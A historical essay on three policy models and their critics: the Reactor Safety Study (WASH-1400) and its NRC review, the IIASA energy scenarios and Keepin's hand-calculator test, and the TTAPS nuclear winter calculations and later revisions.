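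*The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), a book from the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged the study. The study's most consequential critic was Morris Udall, the Arizona congressman who chaired the House committee overseeing the NRC. He wrote to the agency with misgivings, especially about the executive summary. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he said supporters had used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson law, which limits what companies must pay after a nuclear accident. He thought they were treating the study as a near guarantee of safety.

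### The Lewis review

In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-person review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara. Its members included critics of the study, defenders of it and people who had never been involved. In September 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reported that the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

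The group's most striking example concerned control rods, which slide into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. It was one in a trillion if the rods failed independently, and one in a million if one failure in a hundred took the other rods with it. The team multiplied these two numbers and took the square root, which gives one in a billion. An ordinary average gives one in two million, which is 500 times higher. The group wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". It added that critics had concentrated on this calculation because it was well defined enough to argue about, not because it mattered most to the final result.

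The review also criticised the analysis of Browns Ferry. The last four relief valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air, but the study team treated their loss as random and calculated a 63% chance that it could have come earlier, when the danger was greater. The review group remarked that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

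Other errors inflated the estimated risk. The team had mostly ignored the ability of trained operators to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry. With errors in both directions, Lewis and colleagues judged the claimed uncertainty, a factor of five either way, too small, but would not give another figure. The operating record could not settle the matter either. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. The probability of such a record would be more than 98% if the true rate were one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and still 74% if it were one in 1,000.

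The group called the executive summary a poor description of the report and objected to its soothing tone. It found that the Reactor Safety Study had evaded some good criticisms, and that the main text was so hard to follow that outsiders could not check it properly. But it also called the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more, especially to compare dangers. Only Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already proved. The group also complained that the NRC was neglecting the study's most useful finding, the importance of small leaks, human error and transients, which are disturbances that force a reactor to shut down.

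### What the Commission withdrew and what it kept

The NRC accepted these findings in a policy statement of 18 January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the statement to Udall and two other subcommittee chairmen, along with new instructions to the agency's staff.

| Part of the study | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | Withdrew all past endorsement; staff could distribute it only with the Lewis report |
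| Estimate of the overall risk | No longer regarded it as reliable |
| Probabilities of particular events | Staff could use them to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision |
| Model of accident consequences | Staff could not base the licensing of a site on it until they had refined it and tested its sensitivity |
| Fault trees and event trees | Supported their wider use in regulation |

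Viewers of *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* heard that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study. Henry Kendall, a physicist who had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, said on the programme that this demolished the claim that reactors were proven safe. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, replied that the agency had not withdrawn its endorsement and meant to use the study's techniques more effectively. Taylor was closer to the text of the NRC's statement on the method, and the NRC itself told a correspondent that it had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400. But Kendall was right that the agency could no longer offer the study's estimate of overall risk as proof of safety, because it no longer trusted that estimate.

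The withdrawal undid fewer regulations than the publicity suggested. Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the physicist of the same surname, circulated a staff survey from December 1978. The staff had found many documents that mentioned the study, but few licensing decisions in which it had played a substantive part and only three uses that needed reconsidering. One used the study's core-melt estimate as a benchmark for how rarely reactors should fail to shut down. Most official letters that cited the study had left out its uncertainties. The Commission now tried to correct the citations and reassurances that had given the study most of its authority.

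The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, agreed with the review group on most points but not on the direction of the error. It concluded that the study's average was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12, and that if it was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. A twelvefold correction would lower the core-melt estimate to about one in 240,000 per reactor per year. EPRI had an obvious interest in a lower estimate, though the regulators' own staff had also thought the draft too pessimistic in 1974. EPRI also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13, so even the industry conceded that Rasmussen's team had claimed too much precision.

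### Three Mile Island and the return of the method

Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water leak out. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped.

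The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error, the three things that the review group had accused the NRC of neglecting. Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident. This is better evidence than the Pentagon's Vietnam games provide, because the warning was the main finding of a published study, not one of many outcomes that historians picked out later.

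The accident did, however, cast some doubt on the study's overall estimate. American commercial reactors had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years by then. At the study's rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by then was about 2%, and at the lower rate implied by EPRI's correction it was about 0.2%. A single accident is weak evidence about a rate, and this reactor's design differed from the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. Still, the accident made EPRI's claim harder to believe, and it supported the reviewers' complaint that the team had extended results from two reactors to a hundred without widening the uncertainty.

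The NRC's inquiry into the accident recommended much heavier use of quantitative risk analysis. In the early 1980s electricity companies paid for detailed studies of the Zion plant near Chicago and the Indian Point plant near New York, which gave fires and earthquakes far more attention than Rasmussen's team had. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant operator to look for weaknesses in its plant that could lead to a severe accident, and most used probabilistic methods to do it. Two years later the NRC published a study of five plants, including the two from WASH-1400, that used formal expert elicitation and reported wide ranges of uncertainty. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of those two, the estimated risk of a core melt from fire was larger than the risk from all the plant's internal failures combined. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC told its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment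 in all regulatory matters, as far as data and methods allowed, alongside the older engineering rules. Some recent models of AI risk cite WASH-1400 as a precedent.

The difficulty with common causes remained. The 1978 review had listed eight kinds of event that could disable several systems at once, including fires, earthquakes and tsunamis. In 2011 a tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

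On this record, the review did more to preserve risk assessment than to discredit it. The NRC had adopted its recommendation to use the method more widely before Three Mile Island, and in January had given staff until June to write procedures for using it properly. The accident probably did more than the review to make the industry and the NRC act. But if the NRC had still been defending the executive summary in March 1979, the first serious core melt at an American commercial plant would have contradicted the agency's published reassurance, and officials would have found it much harder to argue that the study's fault and event trees were worth keeping.

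## The IIASA energy study and the models that did not matter

In 1981, two years after the NRC stopped vouching for its estimate of reactor risk, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, published two scenarios for the world's energy up to 2030. Scientific bodies from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded IIASA in 1972 so that researchers from both sides of the Cold War could work on shared problems. More than 140 scientists worked on its energy programme over seven years, at a cost of at least $6.5 million. Wolf Häfele, the physicist who led the programme, had earlier run West Germany's project to develop a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns.

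The final report, *Energy in a Finite World*, divided the world into seven regions and gave each a high-growth and a low-growth scenario. Häfele's team said that these were not predictions, but intended them to span "the conceivable evolutions of global energy systems". The team also drew conclusions that it called robust, namely that the world would have to move towards breeder reactors, large solar plants and liquid fuel made from coal, and that nuclear power would supply about 23% of the world's energy in 2030 in either scenario. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983), this meant finishing a large nuclear plant every four to six days for fifty years.

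Häfele and his colleagues presented the results in *Science*, *Scientific American* and many speeches. *Unpacking uncertainty in the modelling process for energy policy making* (Lo Piano, Lőrincz et al., 2021) reports that the European Commission used the scenarios to develop an energy policy, but its source is Häfele himself. A US congressman praised the study as an elegant solution to a global problem. This is good evidence that the study received attention, but weaker evidence of reliance than the NRC's licensing documents provide for the Reactor Safety Study.

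### Three models and a missing link

The study used three computer programs for its scenarios. The first, MEDEE-2, calculated energy demand from assumptions about population, economic growth, lifestyles and efficiency. The second, MESSAGE, found the cheapest mix of fuels and power stations that would meet this demand, within limits on resources and on how fast new capacity could be built. The third, IMPACT, worked out how much capital, labour and material the mix would need.

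The team's widely published diagram showed arrows leading from IMPACT back to the growth assumptions at the start. This feedback matters because a country that spends a large share of its income on power stations may grow more slowly and then need less energy. The team could supposedly repeat the loop until all the figures agreed. But the book's text said the last link existed only "in theory", and the diagram left those words out. Häfele wrote elsewhere that he had used IMPACT reluctantly, and only where no major numerical conclusion depended on it. The team therefore never used the models to check whether the world could afford the scenarios.

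### Keepin's test

Bill Keepin, a mathematician, came to IIASA in 1981 to study these models and was worried by what he found. He set aside their internal workings and checked how much of the output he could reproduce from the inputs with a hand calculator. He accepted the team's figures for energy demand and tested only the supply side.

Keepin began with oil in the region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The inputs listed how much oil the region had in each price category and capped how much it could pump and import in each five-year period. He assumed that the region would import as much as the cap allowed, and that it would pump its cheapest oil as fast as allowed until that ran out, around 2020, and then move to the next category. He drew the results as curves, plotted the computer's output on top as points, and found that the points fell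 almost exactly on the curves.

He could reproduce the coal results with almost no calculation. The inputs capped the region's coal production at the equivalent of 550 gigawatts of continuous power in 1980, 800 in 2000 and 1,000 in 2030, and the model's outputs for those years were the same.

For electricity, he ranked the technologies by cost and let each one expand up to its limit until the total met demand. Hydroelectric power came first at $85 per kilowatt-year, then ordinary reactors at $136, breeders at $143 and coal at about $152. In the high scenario, this matched MESSAGE's results until 2010. The results differed modestly after that because MESSAGE included a penalty for leaving coal plants idle.

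The limits on new plants mostly came from one formula, *y*ₜ = *γy*ₜ₋₁ + *g*, where *y*ₜ is the capacity added per year in one five-year period and *y*ₜ₋₁ is the same figure for the period before. For breeders, the team set *γ* and *g* to 2 and the starting date to 2000. This allowed additions of 2 gigawatts a year in the first period, then 6, 14, 30, 62, 126 and, by 2030, 254. The breeder's steep rise in the published graphs follows this rule until it nears total demand, so the rise came from three numbers the analysts had entered.

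The match was not perfect everywhere. In the low scenario, coal mining in the same region fell below its ceiling after 2010, and in Africa and South Asia it also stayed below the ceiling. In the journal version of his critique, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, Keepin (1984) claimed that several of the principal results had passed through the models unchanged. This claim is a little narrower than his earlier verdict that the models were "largely trivial", and the evidence supports it very well.

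### A model small enough to check

In an invented example with the same structure, a country needs 100 units of electricity in some future year and has three ways to make it. A computer program finds the cheapest combination within the ceilings.

| Source | Cost per unit | Ceiling | Result | Result if nuclear power costs 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nuclear | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
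| Coal | 102 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

The nuclear result is just the nuclear ceiling, and the coal result is what remains after subtracting 70 from 100. But an official might read in the summary that "modelling shows nuclear power supplying half of electricity".

A reader who has the published inputs can detect this without running the program. They can first compare the ceilings with the results and look for columns that match. They can then work out what happens if a ceiling changes. Here, raising the nuclear ceiling from 50 to 55 raises the nuclear result to 55, so the ceiling determined the result. Finally, they can try a crude rule, such as "use the cheapest source until it runs out". If the rule gives the same results, the program's sophistication is no reason to believe them.

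The last column shows a different weakness. When the cost of nuclear power rises by 3%, its share falls from 50% to 20%. Yet if the country kept the old mix, its total bill would be only 0.3% higher than the new minimum (9,210 against 9,180). A program that reports only the cheapest mix doesn't show that the other costs almost the same.

Inputs determine the output of every calculation, so this alone does not make a model uninformative. Rasmussen's fault trees used inputs such as pump failure rates, which engineers could measure separately, and his estimate of core melts was much higher than officials had expected. In the IIASA study, the input was the most coal a region would be able to mine in 2030 and the output was how much it would mine. Nobody had better evidence for the input than for the output, so the calculation could not add any support for the output.

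### How much a small change in cost mattered

Keepin also found that the choice between technologies depended on tiny differences in cost. The inputs set the price of uranium at $66 a kilogram until the cheap supply ran out and at $110 after that. In the region he studied most closely, the cheap supply ran out in 2005. The cost of electricity from ordinary reactors then rose from $136 to $146, which made the breeder, at $143, about 2% cheaper. From that point the scenario built breeders as fast as the formula allowed.

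The date of the switch depended on how much uranium the team put in the cheap category. For Latin America, that category held 1.6% of the total. Keepin calculated that if it had held 8.7%, the low scenario would have had no breeders by 2030.

His most quoted test used the low scenario for the United States and Canada. He raised the cost of nuclear power by 16%. He also raised the limit on coal mining, by what he described as 7%, so that there would be enough coal to replace nuclear power. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77% to zero, and coal's rose from 8% to 85%.

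Häfele and his IIASA colleague Hans-Holger Rogner entered the same changes into MESSAGE, which took about five minutes, and got a different answer. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984), they traced the discrepancy to the 7%. Keepin had compared totals for the whole fifty years, but his scenario needed a ceiling almost 40% higher in 2030 itself.

| Calculation | Rise in nuclear costs | Rise in coal ceiling, 2030 | Nuclear share of electricity, 2030 |
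|---|---|---|---|
| Original IIASA scenario | none | none | 77% |
| Keepin, by hand | 16% | almost 40% | 0% |
| Häfele and Rogner, with MESSAGE | 16% | 7% | about 25% |
| Häfele and Rogner, with MESSAGE | 16% | about 40% | about 3% |

(The last two shares follow from the amounts of electricity that Häfele and Rogner reported.)

The correction is valid, and it shows that running the model year by year can catch a mistake that a hand calculation misses. But it does not make the results robust. In the modellers' own rerun, a 16% rise in one set of costs and a slightly higher coal ceiling still removed two-thirds of the nuclear power. The 16% rise was also a mild test, since by 1982 the real costs of both nuclear and coal-fired electricity had more than doubled from the values in the study. Almost forty years later, Lo Piano and colleagues repeated Keepin's error, giving his 16% and 7% without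 mentioning the correction.

The IIASA team had published a test of costs, but it doubled the cost of all kinds of electricity at once. This left their cost ranking unchanged, and demand fell by only 8%. A 1975 IIASA report had already found that, in an early version of the model, a technology's share could vary from zero to over 70% as its costs changed. Keepin found no mention of this result in the later documentation.

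### Organising judgement

Häfele and Rogner thought that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. The IIASA team had used them only to keep its scenarios consistent, so that a region could not burn coal it had not mined or import oil that nobody exported. It had not used them to make predictions, as physicists do, or to project trends a few years ahead, as economists do. The results lay at the upper limits because solutions to this type of problem always lie on some of their constraints. In their view, the main work had been setting those limits. Coal experts had estimated what Western Europe could mine, and others had considered whether ports could handle the imports. Keepin could easily reproduce the results, they argued, because this work had already been done.

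Much of this is right. Keeping track of supplies and fuels in seven regions for fifty years is hard, and a program that does it reliably is useful even if its results are never surprising. A model can organise judgement without producing the answer, but then the conclusions are only as good as the judgement, and readers need to see the evidence for it. The book called some crucial inputs "guesstimates" and gave few details of how the team arrived at them.

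Häfele and Rogner also argued that the tight constraints were a finding, because they showed how few options the world had. This would be persuasive if the constraints had been physical facts. Some were closer to that than others, but the team chose the parameters for how fast countries could build breeders. MESSAGE also had pollution limits that the team did not switch on. Keepin suspected, but did not prove, that these limits would have left some scenarios with no solution.

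They defended the breeder on different grounds, arguing that ordinary reactors alone would exhaust the world's uranium soon after 2020 or 2030, so breeders would be necessary whatever the exact costs in 2005. That argument may have been worth considering in 1981, but it rests on estimates of uranium and of future nuclear demand, and MESSAGE adds nothing to it.

### Two descriptions of the same models

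Some people at IIASA told Keepin that everyone in the field already knew what he had discovered. Brian Wynne, a sociologist working there, checked this against what the team had published and found that outsiders had been told something different (Wynne 1983, *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*). In some places the team described the scenarios as central to its work and the models as the means of deriving them. Elsewhere, especially after criticism, it described the scenarios as a partial exercise whose numbers people had overemphasised.

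Wynne connected this to two images of scientific authority. In one, people can trust a result because any competent person can check every step, and in the other, because the scientists have a skill, acquired over years, that outsiders cannot fully follow. The IIASA team relied on the first image when it promised policymakers "the factual basis" of the energy problem. It relied on the second when Häfele and Rogner called modelling a craft and described the informal judgements behind the scenarios as a virtue. Either position is defensible, but the first requires full disclosure and the second requires a record of good judgement that others can examine. Wynne thought the team wanted the benefits of both without meeting either requirement.

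This criticism is slightly too harsh about disclosure, because the team published a 570-page volume of inputs, which Keepin needed for his test. But that volume came out after the conclusions, and an earlier critic, Dennis Meadows, had to assess the models without it.

Wynne also distinguished iteration from re-running, which helps explain how the confusion lasted. In iteration, the output of one run is used to correct the inputs of the next by a fixed rule, and somebody else can repeat the process. In re-running, the analysts look at the output, change whatever they think needs changing, and stop when they are satisfied. The documentation described iteration, but the team mostly did re-running. In 1983 IIASA's energy group published a new diagram of its method, in which people made the adjustments and the models had a small supporting role.

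Wynne concluded that the models had worked less as analytical tools than as symbols that gave authority to the team's judgements. Their size and mathematical form made the conclusions look like discoveries. His evidence for the contradictory descriptions is strong because it consists of the team's own words. His evidence that the models persuaded officials is weaker, since he did not measure their influence, and some officials may simply have welcomed a case for building large power stations.

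In *Among the Energy Tribes*, Michael Thompson (1984), an anthropologist at the institute, further challenged the "everyone knew" defence. He compared the modelling to a circular walk, highly instructive but ending where it began, and asked why anyone would spend millions of dollars on it if this was common knowledge: "Either the funders are fools or it is not common knowledge." He admitted that this choice was too stark, since sponsors might reasonably have paid for the data and for contact between Eastern and Western scientists, both of which Keepin also valued. But those reasons would not justify presenting the results as robust.

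### What happened to the study's standing

The NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of Rasmussen's executive summary, but no official body did the same with the IIASA scenarios. Their reputation suffered among specialists. In *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, Leo Schrattenholzer (1992) acknowledged that critics had often attacked the scenarios and that the articles by Keepin and Wynne were still having an effect. He had no reason to exaggerate this, since he had helped to develop MESSAGE.

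Events have also moved outside the range that the scenarios were supposed to span. A plant every four to six days would have meant about 3,000 to 4,600 new nuclear plants by 2030. The world now has roughly 440 working reactors, and only a handful are breeders. Two growth rates combined with one set of costs did not cover the real uncertainty. This does not prove that Keepin was right about the models, because a careful analysis could also have failed to foresee the accidents, costs and politics that held nuclear power back.

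MESSAGE itself stayed in use, much as fault trees had. IIASA kept developing it, and researchers still use its descendants to produce scenarios for international climate assessments. Modellers still disagree about what such scenarios are. Bock and Pfenninger-Lee (2025), in *Rarely pure and never simple*, surveyed more than 160 experts in energy modelling and found them polarised between those who see their work as objective and those who think that values and judgement inevitably shape it. Their answers depended little on their education or the type of model they used, and more on where they lived.

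## Nuclear winter, a simulated catastrophe that could not be tested

While Keepin was checking IIASA's scenarios with a hand calculator, five American scientists were adapting their models of volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms to work out what a nuclear war would do to the climate. They were Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and their study is usually called TTAPS, after their initials. *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) calculated that smoke and dust from a large war could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and cool the land to between −15 and −25 °C. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) admitted that nobody could verify such a result by experiment, "at least not more than once".

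### From warheads to cold

Earlier studies of nuclear war covered blast, fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning forests and cities would also produce enormous amounts of smoke. The TTAPS group quantified this idea. *Nuclear winter*, Levi and Rothman's 1985 review for *Physics Today*, later examined it step by step.

The group's baseline war had about 10,400 explosions with a total force of 5,000 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). A fifth of that force fell on cities and industry. For each type of land, the group multiplied the area burned by the fuel burned per square centimetre, the share of fuel that turned into fine smoke, and the share of smoke that rain did not wash out at once.

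| Where the fires burn | Area (km²) | Fuel burned (g/cm²) | Share turned into smoke | Share left after rain | Smoke (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centres | 12,000 | 10 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Rest of the cities | 228,000 | 1.5 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |
| Forests | 500,000 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |

That makes 210 million tonnes of smoke, and smouldering fires added a little more. The group assumed that a gram of smoke absorbs as much light as a black disc of two square metres. If the smoke spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, its optical depth, a measure of how opaque it is, is about 1.6. When the sun is overhead, a fraction *e* to the power of −1.6, or 20%, of direct sunlight gets through. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light crosses twice as much smoke and only 4% gets through.

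Soot also lets most of the ground's infrared heat escape to space, so the surface keeps losing heat that sunlight no longer replaces. In the baseline case the land cooled by about 30 °C within 20 days and was still colder than normal a year later. The explosions threw up 960 million tonnes of dust, some of it into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The dust made the cold last longer, but without any smoke the temperature fell by at most 7 °C.

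Because light falls exponentially as smoke increases, halving the smoke would let five times as much light through at the lower sun angle. But the smoke figure was the product of four numbers that nobody had measured for a burning modern city. Levi and Rothman gave each number a plausible range and found the total could be anywhere from 4 to 318 million tonnes.

### What a single column of air leaves out

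The TTAPS model was one-dimensional, representing the whole hemisphere as a single column of air. It had height but no latitude or longitude, and so no winds, coasts or seasons. The group spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere at the start and removed it at the rate smoke clears from a normal atmosphere. For the main results they also assumed a planet without oceans, which store a great deal of heat. They estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts.

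Some of the omissions had the opposite effect. In a later three-dimensional model that Levi and Rothman describe, sunlight heated the smoke until part of it rose above the rain clouds. Three weeks after a simulated July war, ten times as much smoke remained as in a run without this effect. The smoke's height also affected the cooling in a one-dimensional model. In one test, smoke spread evenly up to 10 kilometres cooled the surface by 32 °C, while smoke that thinned out quickly with height cooled it by 22 °C.

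The model had passed one test. Sagan (1983) reported in *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, that the team had calculated the cooling after large volcanic eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree, and that the results agreed well with measurements. But volcanic dust mostly scatters sunlight, while the extreme cold predicted after a nuclear war came from soot, which absorbs it. The test therefore supported the part of the model that mattered least to the predicted cooling. The superpowers had also exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before 1963, but those explosions didn't test the prediction because, as Sagan pointed out, they took place over many years, on deserts, tundra and coral atolls, and set no cities alight.

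### The announcement and the threshold

About a hundred scientists discussed the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. Sagan and his colleagues announced them at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November, more than seven weeks before *Science* published the paper. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quoted someone involved in the publicity who thought the timing had been lucky because reporters were coming back from the American invasion of Grenada, where the military had restricted coverage, and needed something else to write about.

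Sagan's article in *Foreign Affairs* turned the result into an argument about policy. He proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war would cause nuclear winter. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads. A convincing first strike on the other side's missiles, airfields and command posts would need between 2,200 and 4,500, so the attacker would probably cross the threshold and freeze its own population even if nobody fired back. Retaliation against cities with just a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal might be enough to cause nuclear winter by itself. Sagan concluded that both countries should cut their arsenals to below the threshold.

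He thanked many people, including McGeorge Bundy and Albert Wohlstetter, for discussing or reviewing a draft, and said that none of them was responsible for his conclusions.

The threshold was the weakest part of the case. The main evidence for such a low figure was a scenario in which 1,000 small warheads, totalling only 100 megatons, hit city centres and caused almost as much cooling as the baseline war. Levi and Rothman found that the TTAPS group had assumed more fuel, larger city centres and a larger share of smoke staying aloft in this scenario than in the baseline, which increased the smoke nearly tenfold. Under the baseline assumptions, the attack would have produced roughly 14 million tonnes, far below the 100 million that Sagan himself gave as the climatic threshold. The area burned was also equal to a tenth of virtually every large city in the developed world. The number of warheads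 is a poor guide to the effect on climate unless the targets are also specified, because the same 1,000 warheads would produce hardly any smoke if they exploded over open desert.

### What the official reviews accepted

In early 1983, before the public announcement, the Pentagon had asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the question. Its committee, which included Toon, Turco and Birks, released its findings in December 1984. The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) was, according to its preface, only an "interim statement". The committee's baseline was a 6,500-megaton war producing 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a possible range of 20 to 650 million. By the TTAPS arithmetic, 20 million tonnes would let through almost three-quarters of the light from a sun 30 degrees above the horizon, and 650 million tonnes would let through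 practically none. The committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects but would not vouch for any particular temperature. Knox (1984), in *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, a memo to colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the committee had still played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires.

Congress also required the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to assess the findings and their consequences for policy. His report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), described the model's limits fairly. It cited a new study of 3,500 targets outside cities, which found that wildfires would produce between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, depending on the season. This is a strong objection to the TTAPS estimate of smoke from forests, but forests supplied less than 40% of the TTAPS smoke.

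Weinberger concluded that American policy was sound and that the science was too uncertain to justify changing it. Yet he used the same science to support a programme that the administration already wanted, writing that even a simple missile defence might reduce the climatic effects more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept. When GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the issue in *Nuclear Winter* (1986), the White House science office complained that merely discussing the policy implications gave the theory too much validity. GAO disagreed and did not change the report.

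A Retro Report documentary shows President Reagan in February 1985 giving nuclear winter as a reason why nobody could win a nuclear war. In it, Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had served on the Lewis review, says Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later testified that nuclear winter had increased his concern about the arms race. Neither statement shows that the model changed a weapon or a war plan.

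### From winter to autumn

Early three-dimensional models had seemed to confirm TTAPS. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, found that the interiors of continents could drop well below freezing within days in any season. But they held the smoke in place for one to three weeks and gave it an absorption optical depth of 3, nearly twice the TTAPS value. Livermore scientists had also found cooling of up to 30 °C in an internal 1983 study, as Portside (2024) reported after the study's release. Sagan counted half a dozen confirmations. Most of them tested how the atmosphere would respond to a lot of smoke, so their agreement was not evidence that a war would produce that much.

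By 1986 the models included oceans, seasons, winds that moved the smoke and rain that removed it. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) in the journal that had carried Sagan's argument. They judged global freezing and human extinction extremely unlikely and rejected the idea of a sharp threshold. People soon began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". In 1990 the TTAPS group itself accepted a much smaller average cooling.

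| Estimate | Type of model | Cooling over northern land |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS baseline, 1983 | One column, no oceans | About 30 to 35 °C |
| TTAPS, rough allowance for oceans | One column | About 25 °C in mid-continent |
| Livermore model, 1984, July war | Three dimensions | Up to 30 to 35 °C under the smoke, little in many other places |
| TTAPS authors' summary, 1990, summer war | Three dimensions | 10 to 20 °C on average, up to 35 °C locally |

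The average therefore fell by roughly half. Some critics went much further than the new models justified. Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*. Sagan's article had said that a fall of 12 to 15 °C would wipe out wheat and corn production in the United States, and the revised average is about that size. Thompson and Schneider still expected serious damage to harvests, including in countries that had stayed out of the war. The amount of smoke also remained as uncertain as before. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for \`nuclear winter' studies* (1986), which appeared in *Nature* in the same month as Seitz's article, showed that published estimates allowed anything from minor to massive effects.

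### Whether to have waited

Some scientists thought the publicity had done lasting harm. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a critic's blog, quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called nuclear winter the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. Sagan had thanked Rathjens for help with his article. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for a lack of scientific integrity. Both are credible sources, but their remarks are evidence of what some scientists thought, not of how far public trust fell.

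The best defence of early publication comes from the Academy's committee, in the summary that Knox circulated. Some reviewers had wanted the committee to say only that nobody could yet calculate the effects. It refused, partly because so many lives were at stake that waiting for a strong scientific case might be unwise. It also feared that readers would mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation. Publicity also brought scrutiny. GAO found that the size of the predicted effects had led other scientists to examine the study critically. Publicity wasn't the only reason for the research, though, since the Pentagon was already paying for some in 1983.

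People who argue over whether the group should have waited to announce its results conflate two very different delays. Waiting for *Science* to print the paper would have taken less than eight weeks and done almost no harm. Waiting for models that included oceans and moving smoke would have taken about three years, during which governments would have been planning for nuclear war without a warning that turned out to be partly right. The group was therefore right not to wait for better models, though it should have waited for the paper.

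A bigger fault was the way Sagan presented the numbers. He opened his article by saying that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence", a line Seitz later quoted against him. Sagan noted that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%, but left the correction out to provide "a small margin of safety". He also left out effects that would have made things worse, so he was not simply exaggerating. A margin of safety suits the design of a bridge, where everyone knows in which direction the numbers err, but in an argument for abolishing most of the world's nuclear weapons it left readers unsure whether they were looking at a best estimate. The international scientific committee SCOPE handled this better in its assessment, aiming for a "middle ground" between minimum and worst cases. The publicity around AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress,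 also left it unclear whether readers were being shown a best estimate.

### The question comes back

Interest revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and other scientists simulated nuclear war with modern climate models. They found that a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8 °C, with about 4 °C of cooling remaining after ten years. A simulated war between India and Pakistan, with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs and 5 million tonnes of soot, cooled the world by a little over 1 °C. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* compares Robock's single-digit cooling with the −25 °C of 1983 as if the predicted effect had shrunk. But Robock's figures are global averages that include the oceans, while −25 °C was a temperature on land.

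In the new models, soot stays aloft for years because the sun heats it and it rises. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations that have since shown this on a small scale, when smoke from Canadian forest fires rose through the stratosphere in 2017. The observations support one part of the nuclear winter argument that was missing from the 1983 model.

Researchers still dispute how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a city fire for the India-Pakistan case and found that little soot would reach that height. Robock and Toon replied that the team had given the fire too little fuel to become a firestorm. The dispute is over two quantities that the TTAPS group also had to guess, how much fuel a city contains and how high the smoke rises.

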